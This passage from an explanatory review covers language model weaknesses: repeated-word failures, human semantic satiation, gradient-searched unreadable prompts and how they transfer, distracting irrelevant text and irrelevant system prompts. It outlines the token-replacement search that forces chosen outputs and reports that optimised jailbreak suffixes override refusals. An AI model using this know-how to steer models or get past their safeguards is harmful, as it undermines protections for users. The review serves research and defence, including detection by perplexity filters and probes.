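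Researchers also disagree about how the large values relate to attention sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the sinks to one early layer that amplifies the first token, which agrees with Yona and colleagues. But *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a change to a model's design that removed the large values and left the sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result from changing how the model rescales its vectors between steps. Models can evidently learn to form sinks without large values, but the Llama and Mistral models, which learned to use large values, may still depend on them to form sinks.

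### Newer models

In the most recent broad test of repeated words, *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber asked models to copy between 25 and 10,000 words, all identical except for one. Accuracy fell with length in every model family. Gemini 2.5 Pro often began to produce unrelated text at 500 to 750 words. At around 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. Claude Opus 4 refused 2.9% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 refused 2.6%. The researchers excluded GPT-3.5 Turbo because a content filter stopped it from returning anything in 60% of the tasks.

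These failures look like the one from 2023, but they may have other causes. Copying a text with one odd word is harder than repeating a word, because the model has to keep track of its place. Some errors occurred with phrases of several words, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", and the averaging argument predicts those less directly. Hong and colleagues did not examine the models' internals. They work for Chroma, which sells a database for supplying models with selected information, and The Decoder's *overloading llms with information leads to worse results* points out that the company benefits if models handle long inputs badly.

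Some newer models have a design that weakens attention sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* added a gate, a learned factor that can shrink a head's output almost to zero, so the head no longer needs a sink to do nothing. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that the gate cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion weights. Rizwan and colleagues did not find this effect in their own tiny models, which have about a million weights each. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 has such gates in the quarter of its layers that use ordinary attention. Kimi K3 has them too, but Rizwan and colleagues note that its developers have not published measurements of its sinks.

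A gate does not let attention count repeated tokens. Identical vectors produce identical gate values, so the copies still look alike. But if the model no longer forms a strong sink at the first token, mistaking a copy for the first token may do little harm. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, or to have published results for the original repetition task on the leading models of late 2026, so whether those models still have the weakness is unknown.

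### When people repeat a word

Repeating a word many times affects people too. The word starts to sound like a meaningless noise, an effect psychologists call semantic satiation. *Electrocortical N400 Effects of Semantic Satiation* defines it as the subjective experience of temporarily losing a word's meaning after producing or perceiving it repeatedly.

Brain recordings suggest that a repeated word does lose some of its meaning for people. The N400, an electrical response in the brain, is normally stronger when a word does not fit the meaning of what came before. *Effects of emotion words activation and satiation on facial expression perception* describes an experiment in which people saw or heard a word 30 times and then judged whether another word was related to it. After the repetitions, the N400 differed less between related and unrelated words. A later experiment that varied the font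 and letter case found that the change came from the word's meaning rather than its appearance.

The trigger is similar to the one that derails models. Thirty repetitions are enough for people to lose a word's meaning. False sinks in the Llama and Mistral models took hundreds or thousands, although Pythia 12B drifted after 50. People can also lose a word's meaning by staring at a single copy of it. *A Lexical Representational Mechanism Underlying Verbal Satiation* mentions an early study in which this took three minutes. A model has no obvious equivalent, because it doesn't spend longer on one token than on another.

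The effects differ more. Satiation makes a word feel strange, but nothing in these studies suggests that it makes people recite unrelated passages from memory. The likely causes also differ, though scientists haven't settled the human one. According to one theory, the brain discounts words it has just processed so that it doesn't confuse them with the current word. After many repetitions, it discounts the current word too. Llama 2 does almost the reverse. It gives the repeated tokens too much attention because it processes them as if they were the start of a text. Judged by trigger, direction and cause, semantic satiation is not a human analogue of the repeated-word failure.

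It may be closer to a milder effect in models. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured how likely 13 open models were to use it in a new sentence, such as one beginning "The word I keep thinking about is". The noun typically became more likely over the first few copies, then less likely as more were added. In Qwen2.5-14B, its average probability was 22% after 3 copies and 6.5% after 30. In three of the models, Wang also measured the probability of another copy directly after the run. That probability rose and then levelled off, so these models could still produce the word.

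People show a similar pattern. *The Mechanism of Word Satiation in Tibetan Reading* summarises earlier studies in which a few repetitions made people quicker to process related words, while many repetitions removed or reversed this advantage. Wang took the idea for the experiment partly from satiation research, but does not claim that the models have anything like human fatigue. As the number of copies grew, each copy received less attention, but in three of the four models examined, the run as a whole received more. These measurements don't establish the cause, because nobody changed the attention to see whether the noun's probability would change with it.

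People could take almost the same test. They would read a noun 3 or 30 times, complete the new sentence with the first word that came to mind, and then rate how meaningful the noun still felt. If they also used the noun less after 30 repetitions than after 3, people would share the models' milder effect, at least in what triggers it and in its direction. If the drop was largest among those who felt that the noun had lost its meaning, satiation would be a plausible cause in people, and researchers could compare it with what happens inside the models.

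## Machine-generated prompts that people cannot read

Glitch tokens and repeated words disrupt a language model, but give an attacker little control over what it writes next. Optimised prompts give much more. An algorithm finds them by searching for an input that makes a model produce a chosen output, and they often look like gibberish to people. Researchers also call them "autoprompts", and call one an "evil twin" if it has the same effect as a particular readable prompt.

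### How the search works

In *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues searched for prompts that make Pythia-6.9B write a given sentence. Pythia-6.9B is an open model that only predicts text. One target sentence was "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." Each prompt had ten tokens, and the model's vocabulary has about 50,000, so there are roughly 10^47 possible prompts, far too many to try them all.

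The algorithm needs a measure of how close a prompt comes to producing the target. If the target consists of the tokens t_1 to t_m, this measure, the loss, is

L(p) = −Σ_k log P(t_k | p, t_1, …, t_{k−1}).

The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to every token of the target, given the prompt p and the target tokens before it. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary prompt and lowers the loss by replacing one token at a time.

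To choose promising replacements, it uses gradients. For each position in the prompt, the gradient g is a vector that measures how quickly the loss would rise if the numbers in that token's embedding increased slightly. Replacing a token with embedding e_old by one with embedding e_new should therefore change the loss by about

ΔL ≈ g · (e_new − e_old).

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and that g = (2, −1) and e_old = (1, 1). A candidate with the embedding (0, 2) would change the loss by 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3, which is an improvement. A candidate at (2, 1) would raise it by 2. The algorithm can rank the whole vocabulary this way without running the model on every candidate.

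The estimate is reliable only for tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so the algorithm used the ranking only to choose which replacements to test. In each round, it shortlisted 256 candidates for every position and drew 256 replacements at random from these. It then ran the model on each resulting prompt and kept the best. Rakotonirina and colleagues stopped after at most 50 rounds and discarded every prompt that did not produce the exact target. They analysed 208 successful prompts, so their results describe prompts that work but do not measure how often such prompts exist.

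This procedure does not reward readable text. The prompt for the film sentence consists mostly of fragments such as "SP" and "184", but it contains the word "critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark.

### Measuring whether two prompts do the same thing

Producing one sentence is a narrow goal. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unreadable prompts that produce the same range of answers as a readable one. They measured the similarity with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a readable prompt p* and another prompt p, it is

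KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ_a P(a | p*) log [P(a | p*) / P(a | p)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers a. The divergence is zero only if both prompts give every answer the same probability. Suppose that there were only two possible answers, and that p* made them equally likely while p gave them 90% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the divergence would be 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

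There are too many possible answers to sum over, so Melamed and colleagues estimated the divergence by sampling 100 answers to the readable prompt p* and averaging log P(a | p*) − log P(a | p) over them. Only the second term depends on p, so the algorithm can reduce the estimate by searching for a prompt p that makes the 100 sampled answers as likely as possible.

For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-4 the same 100 answers and asked it to guess the prompt. When the original was "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4. The optimised prompt, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", had a divergence of 3.7. If the logarithms are natural, a typical answer to the original prompt is about 40 times less likely after the optimised prompt and about 270 million times less likely after GPT-4's guess. Over an answer of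 100 tokens, the second figure amounts to a factor of only about 1.2 per token.

GPT-4's guess is also a different question, since it leaves out "two" and adds a garden. The optimised prompt contains "aerate soil", the letters of "ways", and "két", the Hungarian word for "two". In this example, the gibberish kept, as a word, a detail that the fluent question lost.

The starting point of the search made a large difference. Melamed and colleagues optimised counterparts to 100 prompts on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. When the search started from arbitrary tokens, the result was closer to the original than GPT-4's guess in only 54% of cases. Starting from GPT-4's guess raised this to 92%. The researchers also repeated the second search with a vocabulary restricted to common pieces of English, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens. The results were no worse, so the foreign letters and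 symbols that make such prompts look alien are evidently not essential.

### Transfer to other models

Melamed and colleagues gave the prompts they had optimised on Vicuna to other models and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers fitted the original readable prompts. Answers received the top rating in 71% of cases for Vicuna-7B itself, 75% for Google's Gemini Pro, 62% for GPT-4 and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku.

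This may not show that models share statistical patterns that people miss, because these searches started from GPT-4's readable guesses and some of the original words may have survived. Any model that recognises "aerate soil" has a good chance of giving a suitable answer without any hidden pattern.

A second experiment avoided this problem by starting from arbitrary tokens. It used the Pythia family, a set of models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same order. Prompts from larger models worked very well on smaller ones, while prompts from smaller models worked less well on larger ones. Prompts can therefore transfer without a readable starting point. But models with identical training data are very closely related, so the result provides little evidence about transfer between models from different companies.

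### Separate pathways or shared machinery

A model might process unreadable prompts as badly written text, or it might process them in a distinct way. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared how two older open models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, internally process human and machine-generated prompts. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. The human prompts were ordinary phrases, while an algorithm generated the machine prompts, each five tokens long. The table also gives the perplexity of the prompts, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text. A perplexity of 600 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 600 equally likely tokens.

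| Measure | Prompt | OPT-350m | OPT-1.3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Human | 29.5% | 28.8% |
| Correct answers | Machine | 43.4% | 46.1% |
| Perplexity | Human | 600 | 400 |
| Perplexity | Machine | 40,900 | 30,300 |

The machine prompts worked better even though they were far less like the text the models had learned to predict. Part of this advantage may come from the algorithm tuning its prompts on up to 1,000 examples of each kind of fact, which the people who wrote the human prompts did not do. One machine prompt for the continent task contained the word "Antarctica", which would raise the score by itself if many of the places in the test are there.

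Kervadec and colleagues then recorded which units in the models became active. For two prompts that activate the sets of units A and B, they calculated the overlap

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If one prompt activated units 1 to 6 and another activated units 4 to 9, the overlap would be 3/9, or 33%. Prompts of the same kind overlapped by 33% to 66%, and prompts of different kinds by only 13% to 26%. (These ranges include a third kind of prompt, made of vectors that match no token in the vocabulary.) The units typical of human prompts responded mostly to well-formed words, including verbs and function words such as "why". Those typical of machine prompts responded more to computer code, word fragments and special characters, though only four units in each model met the researchers' criteria for this group.

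The researchers suggest that the models have accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural language. This pathway must depend on training, because the same algorithm found almost no working prompts for versions of OPT-1.3b with random weights. The separation may also shrink as models get larger, since the two kinds of prompt overlapped more in the larger model.

A simpler explanation for the low overlap is that the prompts themselves differ. Two human prompts for the same fact share words and grammar, while a machine-generated string of fragments differs from both. Different inputs will activate different units even if the same units produce the answer. Kervadec and colleagues say they do not know how units that respond to punctuation or code could help a model retrieve a fact, and they did not intervene on those units to find out.

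Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, carried out such an intervention. They optimised prompts on 17 open models with up to 3 billion weights, and on a small model they trained on children's stories. They then trained probes to distinguish optimised prompts from the corresponding natural ones using the activations at the last token. The probes were highly accurate even when using only a few activations, whereas probes that compared natural prompts with other natural prompts did little better than guessing. So the internal difference that Kervadec and colleagues saw also exists in newer models.

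To test whether this difference matters, Melamed, McCabe and Huang found the activations whose averages differed most between optimised and natural prompts. They set these activations to zero, one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. If optimised prompts depended on a separate pathway, removing its most distinctive parts should have changed the predictions much more for them than for natural prompts. In most layers, the change was about the same for both. It was larger than the change from removing random activations, so the chosen activations did matter for both kinds of prompt.

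This is the best evidence against a fully separate pathway, but it leaves room for a partly separate one. In some models, the first and last layers had a stronger effect on the output. An activation that differs greatly on average may not be the one that matters most to how an optimised prompt works, and later layers may compensate for damage to a single earlier one.

Another measurement helps to reconcile the two studies. Melamed, McCabe and Huang applied the unembedding to the vectors in every layer to get a rough prediction at each stage. In models with post-training, a natural prompt and its optimised counterpart led to similar predictions in the early layers, different ones in the middle and similar ones again in the last few. The models seem to reach the same answer through partly different intermediate steps, as the low overlap suggests, while using many of the same mechanisms.

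### What the individual tokens do

Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted, replaced and rearranged the tokens of their 208 prompts to study what each token contributes. They repeated the tests on the readable Wikipedia passages that had originally led the model to write the same sentences, to check whether any strange results were specific to the gibberish prompts or also occurred with ordinary text.

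The researchers first deleted tokens one by one as long as the model still wrote exactly the same sentence. This shortened 73.2% of the optimised prompts, which lost 2.6 of their ten tokens on average. The search had to fill all ten places, so some of the gibberish is just padding. But the researchers could also shorten more than 99.5% of the readable passages, and removed about 61% of their tokens. These passages were longer, with 39 tokens on average, so there was more to remove, but 95% of them had removable tokens even among the last ten. It is evidently normal for much of this model's input to have no effect on what it writes.

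The proportion was 86% for the optimised prompts of Pythia-12B, 60% for three other models and 27% for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only one with post-training. Padding therefore explains less of the prompts' strangeness in the kind of model that people usually talk to.

The last token mattered most and could almost never be removed. The model predicts the first token of the answer from the vector at this position, so the last token has the most direct influence on how the answer begins. It was also the most natural part of the prompt. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the optimised prompts never occur in the Pile, the public collection of text on which Pythia was trained, but the pair formed by the last token of the prompt and the first token of the answer was about as common as pairs in ordinary text. For example, the prompt for the film sentence ended with an opening quotation mark, which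 naturally comes before a critic's verdict. The readable passage for that sentence also ended with a quotation mark.

For the remaining tokens, the researchers tried 10,000 replacements each. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer replacements that left the sentence unchanged, while others had hundreds. Tokens with few such replacements behaved like keywords, because their replacements tended to have related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". Tokens with many behaved like filler, in that some token had to be in that position but it hardly mattered which.

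Replacing some tokens in the prompt changed the model's sentence in a way that made sense. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one prompt, the model wrote about the largest city in Canada instead of the largest city in Arizona. A readable prompt would behave the same way, which suggests that the model uses the meanings of individual tokens rather than responding to the whole string as an arbitrary code. The tendency was modest. When a replacement changed a single word of the sentence, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the original token.

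The prompts were also more than lists of keywords, because shuffling them almost always destroyed the effect, even if the last token stayed in place. Shuffling was equally damaging to the readable passages once the researchers had removed their unnecessary tokens. Melamed and colleagues, who measured changes in the whole range of answers, found that shuffling did less damage to optimised prompts than to natural ones on Pythia, more on Mistral and about the same on Vicuna.

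One of their results seems to contradict the idea that some tokens are filler. They replaced single tokens with a special placeholder for unknown text, which usually damaged optimised prompts more than natural ones, and concluded that even the tokens that look like garbage are important. But the placeholder is an unusual token, and it may disturb the model in ways that deleting a token or inserting a common one does not. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of replacements per token and found that whether a token seems to matter depends on the replacement. This second test is more informative, at least for prompts that aim at a single sentence.

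### Unreadable passages that still contain facts

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for a hidden language. They turned short passages into unreadable strings and tested whether models could still answer plain-English questions about the passages. Their algorithm searched for strings that two open models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could translate back into the original text.

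One set contained 100 passages about invented companies and people, so a model could not answer from memory. Another contained 100 fairly easy arithmetic stories. Duan and colleagues then gave the strings to five models that were not used in the search, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3. The table shows the average share of correct answers. The shuffled version has the words of the original passage in random order, separated by exclamation marks and similar characters.

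| Passage | Invented companies | Arithmetic stories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 98% | 88% |
| Unreadable | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled | 54% | 27% |

The models had not influenced the search, yet they recovered most of the facts about the companies. Their scores varied widely. With unreadable passages, Llama-3-70B scored 93% on the company questions, while Llama-3-8B scored 63%.

These strings are less alien than they look, because the search starts from the shuffled version of the passage and, as Duan and colleagues acknowledge, some original words inevitably remain. One string for a passage about a company launching new packaging begins with the company's name and contains "launched", "initiative" and "nouvelles", French for "new". When the researchers removed the original words from the starting point and barred the algorithm from using them, the results were much worse. The models may therefore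 succeed partly by unscrambling the words that remain.

Models' ability to unscramble the original words cannot fully explain the results, because the shuffled passages contain all of those words and produced much lower scores. The search improved on the shuffled passages by 26 percentage points for the companies and 27 for the arithmetic stories. It may have raised scores by moving related words closer together, adding hints in other languages, or finding tokens that help models for reasons no reader would recognise. Only the last explanation would suggest that models understand a language people do not.

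Duan and colleagues tried to rule out simple keyword reading with another control, in which they kept only the 70% of tokens that most influenced a model. On the arithmetic stories, four models scored 12% to 25% with these shortened passages and 41% to 75% with the unreadable strings. But in the example they print, the comparison is unfair because the shortened passage is missing one of the story's three numbers, and the problem can't be solved without it. The unreadable string contains all three. A better control would keep every number and name and shorten only the rest.

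The researchers' internal measurements also suggest that the model relies on keywords. When they removed tokens from the unreadable strings one at a time, removing those from the original passage usually changed the model's final vector most. As the model read the question, its internal representation of an unreadable passage also moved closer to that of the natural one. The question supplies much of the missing grammar. For example, a question about which company launched a packaging initiative already shows how the company, the launch and the packaging are related.

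Models have some of this ability before post-training. Versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B that had only learned to predict text solved 38% and 42% of the unreadable arithmetic stories after seeing eight solved examples in plain English. Duan and colleagues also converted 1,000 training instructions into unreadable text, left the answers readable, and trained three models on the result. With GPT-4o as the judge, these models won about half of their comparisons with models trained on the natural instructions. Models trained on random or empty instructions did clearly worse, so the unreadable instructions must have contained useful information. But the same kind of search produced these instructions, so the experiment cannot show whether that information was in the surviving words or somewhere else.

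### What people can make of them

Optimised prompts meet the reliability requirement better than most of the weaknesses in earlier sections, because the search has a defined target that the model either writes or does not. The comparison with people is much less complete. The studies describe their strings as unintelligible to humans, but only Rakotonirina and colleagues measured what people understand.

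The four researchers marked tokens in their optimised prompts as important or unimportant, without knowing how many working replacements each token had. The tokens they marked important had a median of 2 working replacements. For those marked unimportant, the paper gives a median of 35 in its detailed results and 15 in its main text, both much higher than 2. On a sample of 50 tokens, all four agreed 63% of the time. People can therefore see some of the structure in these prompts.

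The annotators had an advantage, however, because they could see the sentence that each prompt produced. Someone who has read the film review can easily spot that "critics" is relevant. Predicting the review from the prompt alone would be much harder, and nobody tested that. They were also experts who had designed the study.

A fairer experiment would show people an optimised prompt and ask which of five sentences the model produced from it. Another group would see the last ten tokens of the readable passage instead. If both groups chose correctly far more often than chance, the two kinds of prompt would differ more in appearance than in content. If only the group shown readable text succeeded, the optimised prompts would contain something that models can use and people cannot.

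The passages of Duan and colleagues allow an even more direct test. People could answer the same questions about the natural, shuffled and unreadable optimised versions, with enough time to puzzle them out. They would probably do fairly well on the shuffled versions, since unscrambling a sentence is a familiar kind of puzzle. If they did no better on the optimised versions than on the shuffled ones, while models did 26 points better, the gain from optimisation would be specific to machines, even though people can unscramble words too.

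No comparable test exists for the exact control that the search gives over a model's output, because nobody can calculate gradients for a person.

### Using optimised prompts deliberately

An attacker who wants a particular output needs the model's weights to calculate the gradients, or has to find a prompt using an open model and hope it also works on the target. The search is also slow. Rakotonirina and colleagues needed about 600 hours of GPU time to find prompts for the smallest Pythia model they tested, and settled for fewer prompts on larger ones.

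Optimised prompts can also override refusals. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that such strings crowd out the influence of the user's request just before the answer begins. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, found that this explanation depends on where the string is placed. If the string comes before the request, attention in most layers stays mainly on the request.

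Optimised prompts look strange, which hides their purpose from people but makes them easy for software to detect. In the experiments by Kervadec and colleagues, machine prompts had about 70 times the perplexity of human ones, so a filter could flag text that is too surprising. Melamed and colleagues suggest this defence, and also paraphrasing a prompt before the model receives it, which should break a string that depends on its exact tokens. Melamed, McCabe and Huang propose using their probes to raise an alarm before the model finishes processing the input. An attacker could respond by making the search prefer fluent text. When Melamed and colleagues did this for harmless prompts, the results contained fewer strange tokens but matched the originals less well. A filter for surprising text would also fail to stop ordinary, readable sentences that have no bearing on the question.

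## Readable but irrelevant text that changes answers

An ordinary sentence that has nothing to do with the question can change a model's answer. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, found that models solved fewer arithmetic word problems when the problems contained an irrelevant sentence. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) reports the same for Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat. The drop was larger when the sentence was on the same topic as the problem. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not reliably help, but accuracy rose by 10% to 12% when the model first extracted the relevant parts of the problem and then solved those.

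Those models are long out of date. Researchers have since tested models that reason at length, and have also searched for irrelevant text that improves a model's answers or steers them towards a chosen option.

### A remark about cats

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for remarks that make DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fail at mathematics. R1's long answers make a direct search slow and expensive, so the researchers searched on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper and weaker model from the same company. GPT-4o added text before or after a problem, V3 tried to solve it, and a third model compared V3's answer with the correct one. If V3 was still right, GPT-4o revised the added text, up to 20 times.

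V3 solved 1,618 of 2,000 problems without any additions. The search made it fail on 574 of them, and R1 then failed on 114 of those 574. The researchers checked by hand and found that only about 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning, and that R1 answered about 80% of those incorrectly. By that count, about 55 of R1's 114 failures (114 × 0.6 × 0.8) were genuine.

Rajeev and colleagues then picked three additions that could follow any problem and tried them on 225 other problems, running each version six times. They also tested a smaller model, a version of Qwen trained on R1's outputs. The table shows the error rate as a multiple of the rate on the unaltered problems, using figures from the first version of the paper (March 2025).

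| Added text | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save 20% of your earnings | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| The fact that cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| A question whether the answer might be around 175 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The remark about cats did not raise R1's error rate at all, although the paper's abstract says that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The best-known figure, a tripling of R1's errors from 1.5% to 4.5%, comes from the last row. It counts a problem as a failure if any of the three additions led to a mistake, which gives the model three chances to go wrong. If R1 made mistakes independently 1.5% of the time, and the additions had no effect, the chance of at least one mistake in three attempts would be

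1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4%. For the smaller model, the same calculation turns an error rate of 2.8% into 8.2%, and the researchers reported 8.0%. Real mistakes cluster on hard problems, so three attempts at the unaltered problems would probably produce somewhat fewer failures than this. But the fair comparison is with three such attempts, and the paper compares the combined figure with the ordinary error rate.

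The savings advice and the suggested number each raised R1's error rate. However, 1.5% of 225 problems is only three or four, so a few difficult problems could account for much of the change.

With the additions, R1's answers also more than doubled in length in 16% of cases and those of OpenAI's o1 in 10%, which would make the models slower and more expensive to run. Reasoning models vary in how long they take even on the same problem, and the paper doesn't report how often an answer doubled in length without any addition.

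### Distraction in people

Both remarks that raised R1's error rate contain a number that a solver could use. In one geometry problem, R1 ran into contradictions and settled on 175 because "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175". Such remarks could plausibly mislead people too, through anchoring.

The savings advice led V3 to an equally understandable mistake. A shopkeeper spends $25,000 to open a store, has monthly expenses of $1,500 and recovers the cost in ten months, so her monthly revenue must be 2,500 + 1,500 = $4,000. With the advice added, V3 answered $4,625, which is the correct revenue if she saves a fifth of her profit and uses only the rest to recover the cost (2,500/0.8 + 1,500 = 4,625). V3 apparently treated the advice as one of the problem's conditions. A student might do the same, because textbook problems rarely include irrelevant numbers.

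The fact about cats would be the best candidate for an exploit that works on models but not on people, because it contains nothing to use in a calculation, but it had the weakest effect.

Psychologists have studied how irrelevant details affect people's arithmetic. Shi and colleagues cite one study of how such details disturb inattentive children and another of how they intrude on the working memory of poor problem solvers. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025) cites work by Wang, Fuchs and Fuchs on the skills that predict success at word problems with and without irrelevant information. The irrelevant details in this research resemble those in the model experiments, and the effect goes in the same direction. The cause may differ, since a model can still draw on every token of the problem and a lapse of working memory is therefore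 unlikely to explain its errors.

Rajeev and colleagues state that people ignore such remarks when asked to solve the problem, but did not test this. No study appears to have given people and models the same problems with the same additions. A comparison would need to use problems that people sometimes get wrong and report the results for each remark separately. People might be misled by the savings advice but not by the remark about cats, in which case only the effect of the cat remark could be specific to models.

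### Irrelevant instructions that raise test scores

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's message. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that seem unrelated to a task but improve a model's performance on it. One prompt for school arithmetic casts the model as an archivist who burns each inquiry until a single symbol survives. These prompts are mostly fluent English, unlike the optimised strings that people cannot read.

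The search does not need the model's weights. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote 24 candidate prompts in the style of rituals, watch logs or secret protocols. A filter rejected any candidate that contained a word from a task-specific list, which for mathematics included "number", "equation" and "calculate". The researchers also told Qwen to avoid general encouragement to be correct, precise or careful. But every prompt had to tell the model to answer the user's question directly and finish with a line in a fixed format.

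The researchers tested the surviving candidates on practice questions, kept the best five and had the generator write 24 variations of them. After three such rounds, they used a second set of questions to choose a winner and measured its performance on a third set, which the search had not used.

They ran the search on four models and seven benchmarks. Two covered mathematics, and the other five covered medicine, graduate-level science, elementary science, murder mysteries and a mix of academic subjects. The table compares the average scores with those from a plain instruction to think step by step and from PromptWizard, a program that optimises prompts using knowledge of the task.

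| Model | Step by step | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.8% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

The irrelevant prompts beat every alternative only on Qwen3.5-27B. On the smallest model, they did slightly worse than the plain instruction. On Llama, one of the other six standard prompts, which asks the model to plan before solving the problem, scored 37.9%.

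The comparison with the plain instruction is also uneven, because the search could choose from up to 96 candidates (24 at the start and 24 in each of three rounds). Suppose that the true accuracies of many equally sensible prompts follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation s. The best of 96 would then have an expected accuracy of about

μ + 2.5s.

If s were 4 percentage points (an invented figure), the best prompt would score about 10 points higher than a typical one, whatever the prompts were about. Testing the best prompt on new questions removes the gain that came from luck on the practice questions, but not the gain from having more prompts to choose from. PromptWizard is a fairer comparison because it also searches for prompts. The most informative comparison would apply the same search to prompts that are allowed to mention the task.

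### Whether the scoring creates the effect

Some of a model's apparent sensitivity to prompts may come from how researchers score its answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, with the instructions worded in 12 ways. They scored the answers first with the usual rigid methods, such as exact matching or comparing the probabilities of the options, and then by having another model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

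On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 wordings under the rigid method, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of the four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between rankings under different wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark whose automatic scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, wording made little difference under either method.

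Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. Their evidence supports this for average accuracy, but individual answers were less stable. Human annotators marked models' answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked under 12 wordings. On 27% of the questions, a model was right under some wordings and wrong under others. For graduate-level science, the figure was 48%. Two prompts can produce the same average accuracy while making the model fail on different questions, so a stable average does not prevent someone from changing a particular answer by rewording the prompt.

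The rewordings all preserved the task, so the study doesn't test irrelevant text directly. The criticism also applies less to CatAttack, Rajeev and colleagues' method, because a model judged the answers. However, another feature of the set-up could have distorted the scores in Batorski and colleagues' experiments.

Batorski and colleagues limited every answer to 256 tokens, roughly 200 words. A model that reasons step by step could reach this limit before stating its answer, and would then get no credit. A prompt that merely made the model write less would raise its score. They do not discuss this possibility, but several of their results fit it.

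With the step-by-step instruction, Qwen3.5-27B scored 41.9% on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark of mixed academic subjects. The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, gives 86.1%, probably with much more room to reason. With one of the standard prompts, the 27-billion-weight model scored 54% on school arithmetic, compared with 66% for the much smaller OLMo. The irrelevant prompts improved most on the step-by-step scores on MMLU-Pro (25 points) and graduate-level science (21 points), where a full explanation is likely to be long. They brought no improvement on elementary science, where scores were already about 96%.

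The wording of the prompts supports the same explanation. Batorski and colleagues also searched for one prompt per model that worked on all seven benchmarks. The best one for Qwen3.5-27B, which averaged 73.3%, was an instruction to remove all context and justification and output only the bare result. This prompt is unrelated to the subject of the questions but highly relevant to how the model should answer them. The archivist prompt also calls for as few words as possible.

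### The controls that the researchers ran

Batorski and colleagues used a model's internal vectors to measure how similar the prompts were to descriptions of the tasks. The irrelevant prompts were about as dissimilar as random texts, such as one about restoring the lens of an abandoned lighthouse. This confirms that the irrelevant prompts don't describe the subject of the tasks, but it is weak evidence about whether they contain instructions to be brief. PromptWizard's prompts were nearly three times as long as the irrelevant ones, so the irrelevant prompts' advantage doesn't come from being longer. The length of the answers would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it.

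For another control, the generator replaced most of each prompt with gibberish and kept only a few English words about how to answer. On graduate-level science, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish, 54.4% with the readable prompts and 41.1% with the best standard prompt, so removing the story did not lower the score. The published gibberish example still contains English commands to stop and to write no extra text, as we would expect if brevity were responsible for the gain.

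Not every prompt fits this account. The one for Qwen3.5-27B on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, is an instruction to describe a scribe copying a forbidden text by candlelight. It doesn't request a short answer, yet the model scored 46% with it, compared with 33% with either the step-by-step instruction or PromptWizard. The test had 100 problems, so the model solved 13 more. The scribe prompt may have helped for a reason no reader would guess, or the model may have skipped the description and just answered the question.

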